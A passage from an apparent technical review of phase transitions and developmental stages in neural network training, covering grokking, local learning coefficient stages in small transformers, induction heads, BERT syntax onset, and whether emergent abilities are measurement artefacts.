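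λ is ½ all along the curve ab = s, so a slow drift doesn't need a difference in λ. Grokking doesn't seem to need a singular model either. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, report it in linear regression, which is a regular model as long as no input is a linear combination of the others.

### Is grokking a first-order transition?

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023), Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel connect grokking to phase transitions in how a network represents its inputs. They use teacher-student models, in which one network learns to imitate another. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, their theory has one minimum for memorisation and another for generalisation, and the two exchange stability as regularisation or training time increases. The same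 paper reports that they found hysteresis, where the state depends on the direction of change, and mixed phases, both of which are typical of first-order transitions in physics.

This is close to the geometric account, since two regions compete and one becomes favoured. But knowing which minimum is stable at a given regularisation strength isn't enough to predict how long a single run stays near the other minimum.

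Researchers also disagree about whether grokking is a phase transition and, if so, what type. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) cites work that compares grokking to the slow relaxation of a glass, with no phase transition. The paper argues that a long delay followed by a sharp change doesn't settle the question. It varies the size of the system and tries to rule out a smooth change before testing whether a transition is first-order.

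### What determines the delay?

The accounts based on training dynamics are the most informative about timing. The feature-learning account predicts that a larger output scale lengthens the delay, and the weight-norm account predicts the same for weaker weight decay. Both predictions have held in experiments, but neither gives the step at which a new network will generalise. Cullen and colleagues also cite Bojan Žunkovič and Enej Ilievski, who derived the distribution of grokking times for models simple enough to solve.

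The local learning coefficient (LLC) can be used to rank solutions that fit the data equally well, but not to predict when grokking will happen. Cullen and colleagues treat the timing as a matter of training dynamics. Lakkapragada tried to derive waiting times from free energy in networks that learned modular addition, but the results were inconclusive.

Cullen and colleagues do find an indirect link. They measured the severity of grokking by the average gap between training and validation accuracy over a run, counting only runs that eventually generalised. Runs with higher learning rates had less severe grokking and a lower peak LLC, which they interpret as training avoiding the more complex solutions. But a higher learning rate also moves the network further at each step, which could by itself shorten the plateau and so reduce the average gap over a fixed number of epochs.

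## What has been found in transformers and language models?

Most grokking experiments use small artificial tasks with known right answers. Language models learn from ordinary text, and their loss curves usually look smooth. An early exception was the formation of induction heads, which continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reported that the models became better at using earlier text to predict later text during the short window in which these heads form, and that a bump appeared in the loss curve at the same time.

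The bump was the only stretch of training in which the loss curve didn't flatten steadily. The loss is an average over many thousands of tokens, and Olsson and colleagues point out that learning arithmetic, for instance, would barely change it. They therefore took the bump as a sign of a widespread change in the model. One-layer models had no bump.

Induction takes two layers because one head has to use the output of another. Suppose a tokenizer splits the name Dursley into "D", "urs" and "ley". In the first layer, a previous-token head records at the position of "urs" that "D" came before it. When "D" appears again, an induction head in the second layer uses this record to attend to "urs" and makes it the likely next token. The two heads together form an induction circuit.

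### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tested whether changes like this also appear in the local learning coefficient (LLC). They trained a transformer with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. The model has eight attention heads per layer and none of the fully connected layers that normally follow attention.

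They estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training and divided the run at the plateaus of the resulting curve. To find the plateaus, they smoothed the curve and calculated its slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step. They placed a boundary wherever this slope was zero. The slope may not quite reach zero when the LLC only pauses between two rises or two falls, so they also accepted points where the slope's absolute value had a local minimum below a chosen tolerance.

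The procedure is automatic once its settings are fixed, but Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance and the use of a logarithm. The logarithm doesn't change where the slope is exactly zero, but it changes which near-zero slopes fall within the tolerance. An LLC that rises by 0.001 per step has a logarithmic slope of 1 at step 1,000 and 10 at step 10,000, so a slow rise late in training is less likely to count as a plateau.

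| Stage | Steps | Main change found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | Predicts the next token from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | Uses token positions and learns common short sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads develop |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | None found |

For LM1, Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each pair of consecutive tokens occurs in the training data, then measured the cross-entropy between these bigram frequencies and the model's predictions. The cross-entropy was lowest around step 900, only 0.3 nats above the minimum possible value. At that point the model predicted the next token nearly as well as is possible from the current token alone.

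Two measurements were used to study LM2. The first set the positional embedding to zero, which removes the model's information about where each token is in the text. This made almost no difference to the loss before step 900 but raised it afterward. The second was an n-gram score, where an n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. The score divides the loss at position n of ordinary text by the loss on the last token of 1,000 common n-grams, so it rises when the loss falls by a larger proportion on the common n-grams than on ordinary text. The score rose sharply for sequences of three and four tokens during LM2.

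To study the induction circuit, they used sequences of random tokens, so that no head could benefit from familiar phrases. The previous-token score is the share of attention that a head gives to the token just before the current one. It rose in two first-layer heads during LM3 and LM4. The prefix-matching score, taken from Olsson and colleagues, uses sequences in which the same token appears once in each half, and measures how strongly a head attends from the second occurrence back to the first. It rose in two second-layer heads during LM4. In-context learning, measured as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, improved at the same time.

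The matches at steps 900 and 17,000 are fairly clear. LM3 is harder to connect to a distinct event because the induction circuit developed across three stages, from LM2 to LM4. During LM2, some first-layer heads began to attend more to the previous token, and the heads of the future induction circuit began to read each other's output before the model's predictions showed any sign of induction. The two previous-token heads kept developing through LM4. Hoogland and colleagues describe the overall match as rough and don't compare it with the match that randomly placed boundaries would give.

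The first four stages appeared in all five runs, which used different random seeds. In three of the runs, LM5 split further. The interpretations in the table apply to the main run.

At step 900, a one-layer version of the model went through the same change as the two-layer model, from relying on bigrams to using position and longer sequences. This change was the first LLC boundary in the two-layer model but the second in the one-layer model, whose LLC had already turned and begun to fall at about step 400. Hoogland and colleagues didn't investigate why, but they note that this earlier fall came before a bump in the loss, much like the fall in LM3. A one-layer model can't form the induction circuit, so a fall in the LLC followed by a bump in the loss isn't a specific sign of induction.

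### A transformer that learns regression

The second model was a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learned linear regression from examples in its input. As in the task that Carroll and colleagues later used, y is t·x plus noise, but here each input has at most eight pairs (x, y) and each x has four numbers. Every input also has a new vector t instead of one from a fixed list, so the model can't memorise the vectors.

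| Stage | Steps | Main change found |
|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0 to 1,000 | Predicts values near zero for every input |
| LR2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | Learns to use the earlier pairs |
| LR3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | Weights shrink in earlier layers too |
| LR5 | After 320,000 | None found |

In LR1, the model learned the best prediction that ignores the earlier pairs, which is zero because the vectors t average to zero. Slightly after the end of the stage, the mean square of the model's output fell to 0.1, which is less than the noise variance of 0.125. Similarly, the language model learned the best prediction from the current token before it learned to use the context.

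Hoogland and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on early and late pairs. Early in LR2, the model improved on the first few pairs but temporarily got worse on later ones. Its use of the later pairs stopped improving at about step 23,000, while its use of the first few kept improving until the end of training. The LLC curve has no boundary at step 23,000, so it doesn't show every change in behaviour. Hoogland and colleagues expect it to separate only large-scale changes.

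They tested robustness by increasing the spread of the inputs x. In LR3, the model got worse on the larger inputs, although it continued to improve on typical ones. Meanwhile, many weights in its final normalisation layer shrank towards zero. These weights multiply the model's internal signals just before the output, so the output came to depend on only a few of the model's 64 internal dimensions. Training included no weight decay or other explicit penalty that would have caused this.

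All five seeds went through the same five stages with little variation. The first two boundaries between stages were also clearly visible in the loss, unlike in the language model, so the LLC adds little information at those boundaries.

### Stages in which the LLC falls

The estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) fell during stages LM3, LR3 and LR4. Neither of the main theories of stagewise learning predicts this fall. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, deep linear networks learn functions of increasing rank, and in the usual Bayesian account, the posterior moves to solutions with a lower loss and a higher LLC.

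During LR3 and LR4, the regression model kept improving on typical inputs while its estimated LLC fell. This is a particular problem for the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, the proposal that each transition in training has a counterpart in the posterior. Such a change has no Bayesian counterpart unless the constant terms in the free energy produce one. A stage this long and gradual also may not be a move between two critical points. Hoogland and colleagues call a theory of these stages an open problem.

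They suggest that the shrinking weights explain part of the fall in the regression model's LLC. If a normalisation weight and its bias are both exactly zero, the weights applied to that dimension no longer affect the output. Each weight freed this way lowers λ, the exact LLC, by ½ if it previously affected the loss quadratically. Losing one dimension in front of a layer with 64 outputs would free 64 such weights and lower λ by 32. A similar argument applies to attention heads that always ignore certain positions, and several heads in this model developed fixed attention patterns.

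In the trained model, however, the weights only come close to zero, and the exact λ doesn't change until they are exactly zero. The estimate can fall earlier, because the tether in the random walk makes directions of low curvature count for less. In the regression experiment, the tether was as strong as the pull of the loss in a direction of curvature 1, so a direction of curvature κ contributes ½·κ/(κ + 1) to the estimate in a quadratic landscape. If a normalisation weight shrinks from 1 to 0.1, the curvature in the direction of a weight that multiplies its output falls by a factor of 100. If that curvature fell from 10 to 0.1, the direction's contribution to the estimate would fall from 0.45 to 0.05, but its contribution to the exact λ would still be ½. The falling estimate is therefore good evidence that the model became less sensitive to its weights, but not that its solution became more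 singular.

The language model's settings were different. The paper's text gives nβ as about 22 and γ as 100 (a table gives 200), so directions with a curvature below about 4.6 counted for less than half their full weight. But these settings also reduce the error from the slope of the loss, which Cai found to be severe in other networks. By Cai's formula, a gradient of length g would lower the estimate by about 4.7g², which is small unless the slope is steep. The slope alone is therefore less likely to have produced the stages, but the estimate depends mainly on directions with higher curvature.

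Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC in the regression model with the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The two Hessian measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. From about step 20,000 to step 40,000 the LLC rose while both Hessian measures fell, and after about step 120,000 the LLC fell while they rose. The LLC curve therefore contains information that these measures miss, but such a difference can arise without singularities. In a quadratic landscape, the trace is the sum of the curvatures, while each direction adds at most ½ to the LLC estimate.

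The paper's title says that degeneracy drives development, but the experiments are observational. When a circuit forms, it changes the loss landscape around the current parameters, so a change in the LLC can be a result of the new structure rather than its cause. Hoogland and colleagues leave establishing a causal connection to future work.

### The LLC of a single attention head

One LLC for the whole model can't show which part is changing. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore estimated an LLC for each of the 16 attention heads of the same language model. For each estimate, they let the random walk change only that head's weights. They could also measure the loss on a chosen type of text instead of the training data.

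These values don't add up to the LLC of the whole model, as the network abx illustrates. At a solution with a positive target slope, changing a or b alone raises the loss quadratically, so each has an LLC of ½, but the LLC of the pair is also ½ because the two can compensate for each other. If the target slope is zero, changing either one alone at the origin has no effect on the loss, so each has an LLC of 0, while the LLC of the pair is still ½. A head's LLC therefore measures how precisely its weights must be set when the rest of the model is held fixed.

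The LLC curves of the 16 heads were similar early in training and then separated. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues grouped the curves with a standard clustering algorithm, and the groups matched the types of head they had identified from behaviour: previous-token heads, a current-token head, induction heads and multigram heads. Multigram heads help predict common token sequences, including ones with gaps. In the second layer, heads that memorised more of these sequences tended to have higher LLCs, and heads with simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets, had lower ones. This fits the interpretation of the LLC as the amount of information needed to specify the weights.

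The two induction heads provided a stronger test. Their final LLCs on the training data were almost the same, but one had a clearly higher LLC on computer code. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. They tested this by disabling each head in turn and looking at which of the model's predictions suffered most. For the head with the higher LLC on code, these involved more punctuation and special characters, which supported the researchers' prediction.

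The method also led researchers to a circuit they hadn't known about. They measured each head's LLC on text generated by a one-layer model, which contains only the simpler patterns such a model can learn. Around LM3, these values began to fall relative to those on ordinary text, even for first-layer heads that remained multigram heads throughout training. This suggested that the heads were shifting from handling simple sequences to supporting heads in the second layer.

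Further experiments supported this. At step 8,500, one of the first-layer heads helped predict a varied set of sequences. By the end of training, disabling either that head or a particular second-layer head mainly harmed the prediction of closing brackets. When Wang, Hoogland and colleagues disrupted only the signals from the first-layer multigram heads to that second-layer head, predictions for nested brackets got worse. The same disruption at the end of training hardly affected predictions for brackets without nesting.

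This reorganisation might explain why the whole model's LLC falls in LM3, though nobody has shown that it does. Hoogland and colleagues had suspected that the fall might involve interaction between heads.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues don't know the true LLCs and rely on their estimates to rank the heads correctly. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's later comparison, plain SGLD sampling produced inconsistent curves for single heads in a four-layer transformer, which is a reason for caution. The experiments with disabled heads are therefore important, because they don't depend on the sampler.

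### Which tokens does a head affect?

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the same 3-million-parameter model by measuring susceptibilities. Each susceptibility relates one head to one token in its context. The random walk again changes only that head's weights, and at each step they recorded the rise in the overall loss and the loss on that token minus the overall loss. The susceptibility is the negative of the covariance between these two quantities.

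For example, suppose a head helps predict "urs" after the second "D" in a text about the Dursleys. Changes that damage the head raise the overall loss a little and the loss on "urs" a lot. The two losses rise together, so the susceptibility is negative. If the head instead makes a token less likely, damaging it tends to lower the loss on that token, and the susceptibility is positive.

The susceptibility is approximately proportional to how quickly the head's LLC estimate changes if that token becomes slightly more common in that context, so it connects the loss landscape to particular pieces of data. The model has 16 heads, so each token in context has 16 susceptibilities. Wang, Baker and colleagues used a standard algorithm to plot each set of 16 as a point in two dimensions.

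At step 900, a single direction accounted for 98.8 per cent of the variation among the lists. It separated tokens that nearly all heads supported from tokens that nearly all heads opposed. This share had fallen to 95.2 per cent by the end of training. By then, word endings, numbers, repeated sequences and other kinds of token occupied different parts of the plot. Most of this separation appeared during LM4. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second direction's share of the variation among induction tokens grew from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent. In the first layer, the previous-token and current-token heads had the largest weights in this direction. Most weights in the second layer were negative, and the induction heads had the least negative ones.

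The susceptibilities of induction tokens began to change slowly at about step 2,000, well before they changed rapidly. The measure of how strongly the induction heads read from the previous-token heads also rose gradually from then, and more steeply from around the start of LM4. The rapid change in LM4 therefore followed a long, gradual buildup, as in the adding network, whose attention pattern grew while its loss was still flat.

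In the plots, a group of space tokens also separated from the other tokens during LM2 and LM3. Tokens further out in this group tended to have more spaces before them, sometimes hundreds. Wang, Baker and colleagues infer that the model learned to count spaces, but they don't know how. The tokenizer makes separate space tokens unusually common, which may explain why this structure is so prominent.

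Four training seeds produced similar plots, although different heads took on the same roles. However, the main plots show only four checkpoints, which Wang, Baker and colleagues chose to match the LLC stages. The plots therefore illustrate what happens in those stages but don't independently identify the boundaries. The researchers conjecture that these changes correspond to specific changes in the geometry of the landscape.

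### Syntax in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, also found a sudden change in a much larger model, the base version of BERT, which has about 110 million parameters and predicts missing words. Its loss dropped steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000 in every training run.

They found two changes within this drop. At the first, which they call the structure onset, some attention heads rapidly began to focus on grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. They measured this by trying to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from the attention weights alone. At the second, the capabilities onset, the model became much better at BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a similar ungrammatical one. They placed each onset at the point where the slope of the relevant curve increased the most.

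The order suggests that the attention structure makes the grammatical ability possible, but timing alone can't establish this. Across random seeds, models with more of the structure weren't better at the tasks. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues therefore intervened during training by adding a loss term that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which they trained each model further before testing it.

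| Grammatical attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither onset was clearly visible and the model did worse on grammar. This is much stronger evidence that the structure plays a causal role than a coincidence in timing would be. But the model still scored 67 per cent on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50, so it must have learned some grammar in another way. Rewarding the structure didn't improve the final grammar score and made the loss much worse, so more of the structure isn't always better.

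The penalised model had its own early drop in the loss, at about step 6,000. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues interpret this drop as the model learning a different strategy, which normally competes with grammatical attention. When they removed the penalty well before the drop, the structure onset (the sharp rise in grammatical attention) came sooner and was stronger than usual. When they removed it during the drop, the final model was worse on every measure than when they removed it earlier or later. After long suppression, the structure onset never came. The benefit of brief suppression was small. At 100,000 steps it was statistically significant only for the loss, and it disappeared with longer training.

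They also measured the model's complexity by its intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions its internal representations vary in. This fell for most of training, steeply just before the structure onset, but rose between the two onsets. This resembles what happened in the small language model, where the LLC fell in LM3 and rose in LM4 as the induction heads formed.

The resemblance is only suggestive, because the intrinsic dimension describes the model's representations, not its loss landscape. Hoogland and colleagues note that the Fisher information, which is more closely related to the LLC because it measures sensitivity to the parameters, rose at the same time. However, the experiments manipulated attention, not degeneracy, so they don't show whether the geometry of the landscape contributed to either onset.

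### Larger language models

Studies of larger models have mostly measured behaviour. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), Pythia-1B's accuracy on BLiMP rises from near chance to above 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. The similarity between the model's internal signals at different checkpoints also changes markedly in this period.

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar sequence in Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The study compared the probabilities each model gave to correct and incorrect word forms, such as "books" and "book" after "I love". The preference for correct forms started to grow before 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. The models' word representations settled only after 100 billion tokens. These results show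 that large models also acquire abilities in a recognisable order, but neither study measured the loss landscape.

*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian during training, mainly in LLaMA-2-type models with 93 and 170 million parameters. These eigenvalues were very low at the start, jumped after the first update, and then fell sharply early in training. Earlier work on smaller networks had often found that training instead moved towards sharper regions.

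The early sharpness can cause a plateau without any saddle point. If the largest curvature is Λ, gradient descent is unstable when the learning rate η exceeds 2/Λ. Just below that limit it is stable but slow, because the loss reduction that Zhou and colleagues can guarantee for a step is proportional to

η(1 − ηΛ/2).

For Λ = 1,000, nearly doubling the learning rate η from 0.001 to 0.0019 cuts the guaranteed progress from 0.0005 to 0.000095, about a fifth as much. Training normally begins with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. When Zhou and colleagues shortened the warmup to 16 steps, the loss reached a plateau around the end of the warmup in every setting, with higher spikes at higher learning rates. A longer warmup keeps the learning rate low until the landscape has become flatter. A plateau early in language model training may therefore reflect the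 learning rate rather than an ability the model has yet to acquire.

Later in training, the noise from batches had more influence on the landscape. Small batches led to wider basins, and large batches to narrower basins with a lower loss. Changing the batch size or learning rate can therefore change the geometry around a model, even if the model doesn't acquire a new ability. Anyone who looks for developmental stages in a large model would have to separate these effects from learning. Zhou and colleagues wanted to improve training schedules and did not try to match their two phases to particular abilities.

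Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC for much larger models, Pythia checkpoints with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but they compared the estimates with how far each model could be compressed, not with the formation of circuits or abilities. Hoogland and colleagues' language model, with about 3 million parameters, is the largest covered here in which LLC plateaus have been matched to specific changes in structure and behaviour. BERT is between the two in size, but the evidence there shows a rise in complexity around one event, not a division of training into stages. In the Pythia models, researchers could look for a corresponding change in the LLC between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, when grammar improves rapidly.

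## Are the jumps real or produced by the measurement?

The rapid rise in Pythia-1B's grammar score may not reflect an equally rapid change in the model. A sentence pair counts as correct if the model gives the grammatical version even a slightly higher probability than the ungrammatical one. A small, gradual shift in many probabilities could therefore look like a sudden gain in grammatical ability. The same doubt applies to any score that counts right answers.

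### Abilities that appear with model size

Most of the debate about measurement concerns model size rather than training time. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, while those with 13 billion or more scored higher. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, did better than guessing, but even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did not. Wei and colleagues called these changes phase transitions. Each point on their curves is a separately trained model, so the curves don't show whether any one model learned the ability abruptly.

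Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of score can produce the jump. Suppose an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. The whole answer is then right with probability p^L. The table shows the effect for L = 10.

| Accuracy per token | Share of answers fully correct | Wrong tokens per answer |
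|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

As accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.98, the exact-match score rises from 0.11 to 0.82, but the number of wrong tokens falls linearly. A small test makes the early progress even harder to see, since the model in the first row would probably score zero on 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the measurement produces the jumps, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match, which requires the whole answer to be correct. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92 per cent of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent appeared under exact match or multiple-choice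 accuracy. That figure would be more informative if compared with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained image-compressing networks whose average error fell smoothly with size. When they counted only the images with an error below a cutoff, a new ability seemed to emerge.

Their formula also limits how sharp a jump exact-match scoring can produce. If ℓ is the loss per token, then p = exp(−ℓ) and the exact-match score is exp(−Lℓ). For the score to rise from 0.1 to 50 per cent, ℓ must fall tenfold, whatever the length of the answer. If ℓ falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of parameters, this requires a model 100 times larger. A jump between two models of similar size would therefore need a sudden fall in ℓ. However, the available sizes are often far apart. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer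 and colleagues could query went straight from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters.

### Replies to the objection

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that exact match can hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved with model size even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a long answer entirely right. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice accuracy has a threshold too. The LaMDA models' jumps on such tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities.

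*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes how Schaeffer and colleagues decided which BIG-Bench results were emergent. Their measure divides the total rise in performance by a typical difference between neighbouring models. Four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent get a value of 8.5, which is below the cutoff even though the last step is a jump of 70 percentage points. The survey still considers some tasks discontinuous despite Schaeffer and colleagues' objection, including modular arithmetic and translation from the phonetic alphabet.

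Stronger evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). They trained more than 30 language models and plotted performance against the loss on the training text instead of model size. On the exam questions of MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually along the same curve. The threshold was the same on two sets of mathematics problems.

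For the exam questions, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability of the correct answer and still found the threshold. The Brier score was already falling before the threshold and also began to fall faster there. The earlier fall need not reflect any knowledge, because a model answering four-option questions can lower its average score from 1.5 to 0.75 by giving each option 25 per cent instead of being certain of a random one.

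These curves bend at the threshold rather than jump. The bend may also come from the multiple-choice format, which a model has to handle before its score can reflect what it has learned. That wouldn't explain the results on the mathematics problems, which aren't multiple choice, but Du and colleagues scored those only by exact match.

The objection to thresholds doesn't apply to a drop in the training loss, because the loss is continuous. In the adding network, it fell quickly within a single run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because sharp changes also appear in continuous measures, losses on single examples and internal representations.

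*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* presents simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, as evidence of a real reorganisation. But these measures aren't independent, because one change in which words a model produces could move all of them at once.

### Logarithmic axes

A logarithmic time axis can create an apparent plateau. Suppose the loss is exp(−t/1000) after t steps. It falls fastest at the start, but it is still 0.99 at step 10 and 0.90 at step 100, so on a logarithmic axis from 1 to 10,000 it looks nearly flat for the first half and then drops.

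The same distortion affects late changes. In the division task of Power and colleagues, accuracy on unseen equations rose between about step 100,000 and step 1,000,000. That interval takes up a sixth of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, but nine tenths of a linear one. The long delay is real on either axis, but the rise looks sudden only on the logarithmic one. A linear axis can make early changes look sudden instead. If it covers 100,000 steps, a gradual decline from step 100 to step 1,000 takes up less than 1 per cent of its length and looks like a vertical drop.

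A true break in a curve, or in its slope, survives any smooth change of the time axis. Steepness does not.

### Averaging over skills

Suppose a model learns 100 equally important skills, one every 1,000 steps, and the loss on each drops within 100 steps. The total loss then falls in 100 small steps, which look like a smooth slope on a plot of the whole run. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues that ordinary loss curves hide many jumps in this way, and presents a method, POLCA, for finding them.

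1. At each checkpoint, find the directions in parameter space in which the loss curves most strongly. Keep those in which movement lowers the loss over the whole run.
2. For each training example, estimate how much of its change in loss came from movement in each direction. The main term is the gradient in that direction times the distance moved, and a second term corrects for curvature.
3. Group the examples whose losses change at similar times in the same direction.

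One test of POLCA used a transformer that adds three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions. POLCA also found the examples in which the model has to carry a digit, a skill that did not show up in the ordinary curves.

Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the time when the slope of a curve increases most. Every curve has such a time, including one with no breakthrough, so finding one doesn't show that a jump exists. The formula as printed also marks the end of a drop rather than its start, because the slope of a falling loss is negative and increases when the fall slows.

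Other evidence doesn't depend on this formula. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work by Chang and colleagues (2024), who followed the loss on a million individual tokens in five training runs. Some of these losses changed suddenly, at points that recurred from run to run, which random fluctuations wouldn't do.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues saw something similar in the BERT model whose grammatical attention they had penalised. Its overall loss declined smoothly after an early drop, while its predictions from contexts of different lengths improved in separate jumps. In the ordinary model, these jumps all seemed to coincide. But they had saved fewer checkpoints around that time, and they point out that this alone could make separate jumps look simultaneous.

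### Averaging over runs

If many runs each have a sharp drop at a different time, their average declines gradually. Averaging over model sizes raises a similar problem. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) studied it by training small transformers from hundreds of random seeds. The networks learned to add numbers with up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

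At many sizes the networks formed two clusters, those that could handle the longer numbers and those that couldn't. As the networks got larger, the most common score jumped from low to high. The mean score rose more gradually, as did the share of networks with at least 20 per cent accuracy, except between two and three layers.

Suppose successful networks score 0.9, the others score 0, and the success rate rises from 40 to 60 per cent as networks get larger. The mean score then rises only from 0.36 to 0.54, but the median rises from 0 to 0.9. A researcher who trains one network at each size would probably see a jump, and the size at which it appeared would depend partly on luck.

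The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer. So exact match doesn't produce the difference between individual networks. The clusters appeared abruptly, once the networks had three layers or two attention heads per layer. They interpret this size as the minimum at which a network can learn the general method. The most common score jumped only at larger sizes, so a curve with one network per size can badly overestimate the minimum.

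They found the same split in a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer 80 times, then trained each copy on news text mixed with 10 per cent MMLU questions. Some copies answered in the required format and scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing, while others scored near zero. The losses also formed two clusters, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). However, the clearest difference between the clusters is mastery of the format rather than knowledge of the subjects.

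### Hidden progress on parity

Even a real drop in the loss can follow a long period of gradual change. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied networks that learn parities. Each input is a list of n numbers, each 1 or −1. The correct answer is the product of k of them, and the network has to discover which k. With n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible sets, and a wrong guess gives no hint, because the product of any other set of the numbers is uncorrelated with the answer.

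Most of the networks stayed near chance for a long time and then improved quickly. Training did not appear to be a random search for the right inputs. Such a search sometimes succeeds almost at once, but none of the networks did in a million trials. The waiting time also depended mainly on the initial weights, not on the random batches.

Barak and colleagues show that the gradient favours the relevant inputs from the start, and that SGD gradually amplifies this small advantage. The process is easiest to follow in a network that multiplies k weighted sums, each over its own group of inputs, with one relevant input per group. While the output is small, a relevant weight grows in proportion to the product of the other relevant weights, and the irrelevant weights receive no systematic push. For k = 3 and equal relevant weights w,

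dw/dt = w²,

the same equation as for a chain of three small layers. If w starts at 0.01, it reaches 0.02 at t = 50, 0.1 at t = 90 and 0.5 at t = 98. The correlation between the output and the answer is w³, which is 0.000008, 0.001 and 0.125 at those times. Most of the wait is over before the correlation is large enough to affect the loss noticeably.

By contrast, 1/w falls at a constant rate, from 100 at the start to 2 at t = 98, so whether the run looks steady or abrupt depends on the measure. Nanda and colleagues used progress measures to find similar gradual change before grokking.

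The plateau depends on the network as well as the task. In two of the wider networks, which raise each neuron's input to the power k, the error began to fall immediately.

### Sharp changes from smooth parts

An abrupt change in a whole network can also come from many parts that change smoothly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites experiments by Singh and colleagues (2024) in which many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour. The heads' effects were roughly additive, and together they produced a sharp transition.

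The step from a network's internal scores to its probabilities can add to the sharpness. Suppose 20 heads each raise the score of the correct token steadily from 0 to 1, while 50,000 other tokens keep a score of 0. If the total score is z, the correct token has probability

e^z/(e^z + 50,000).

This probability rises from 10 to 90 per cent as z goes from 8.6 to 13.0, which takes about a fifth of the period. The loss on that token falls almost steadily until z is close to 11. The probability makes steady growth in z look sudden even though it is a continuous measure, so replacing a threshold with a probability doesn't always remove the distortion.

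### What physics requires

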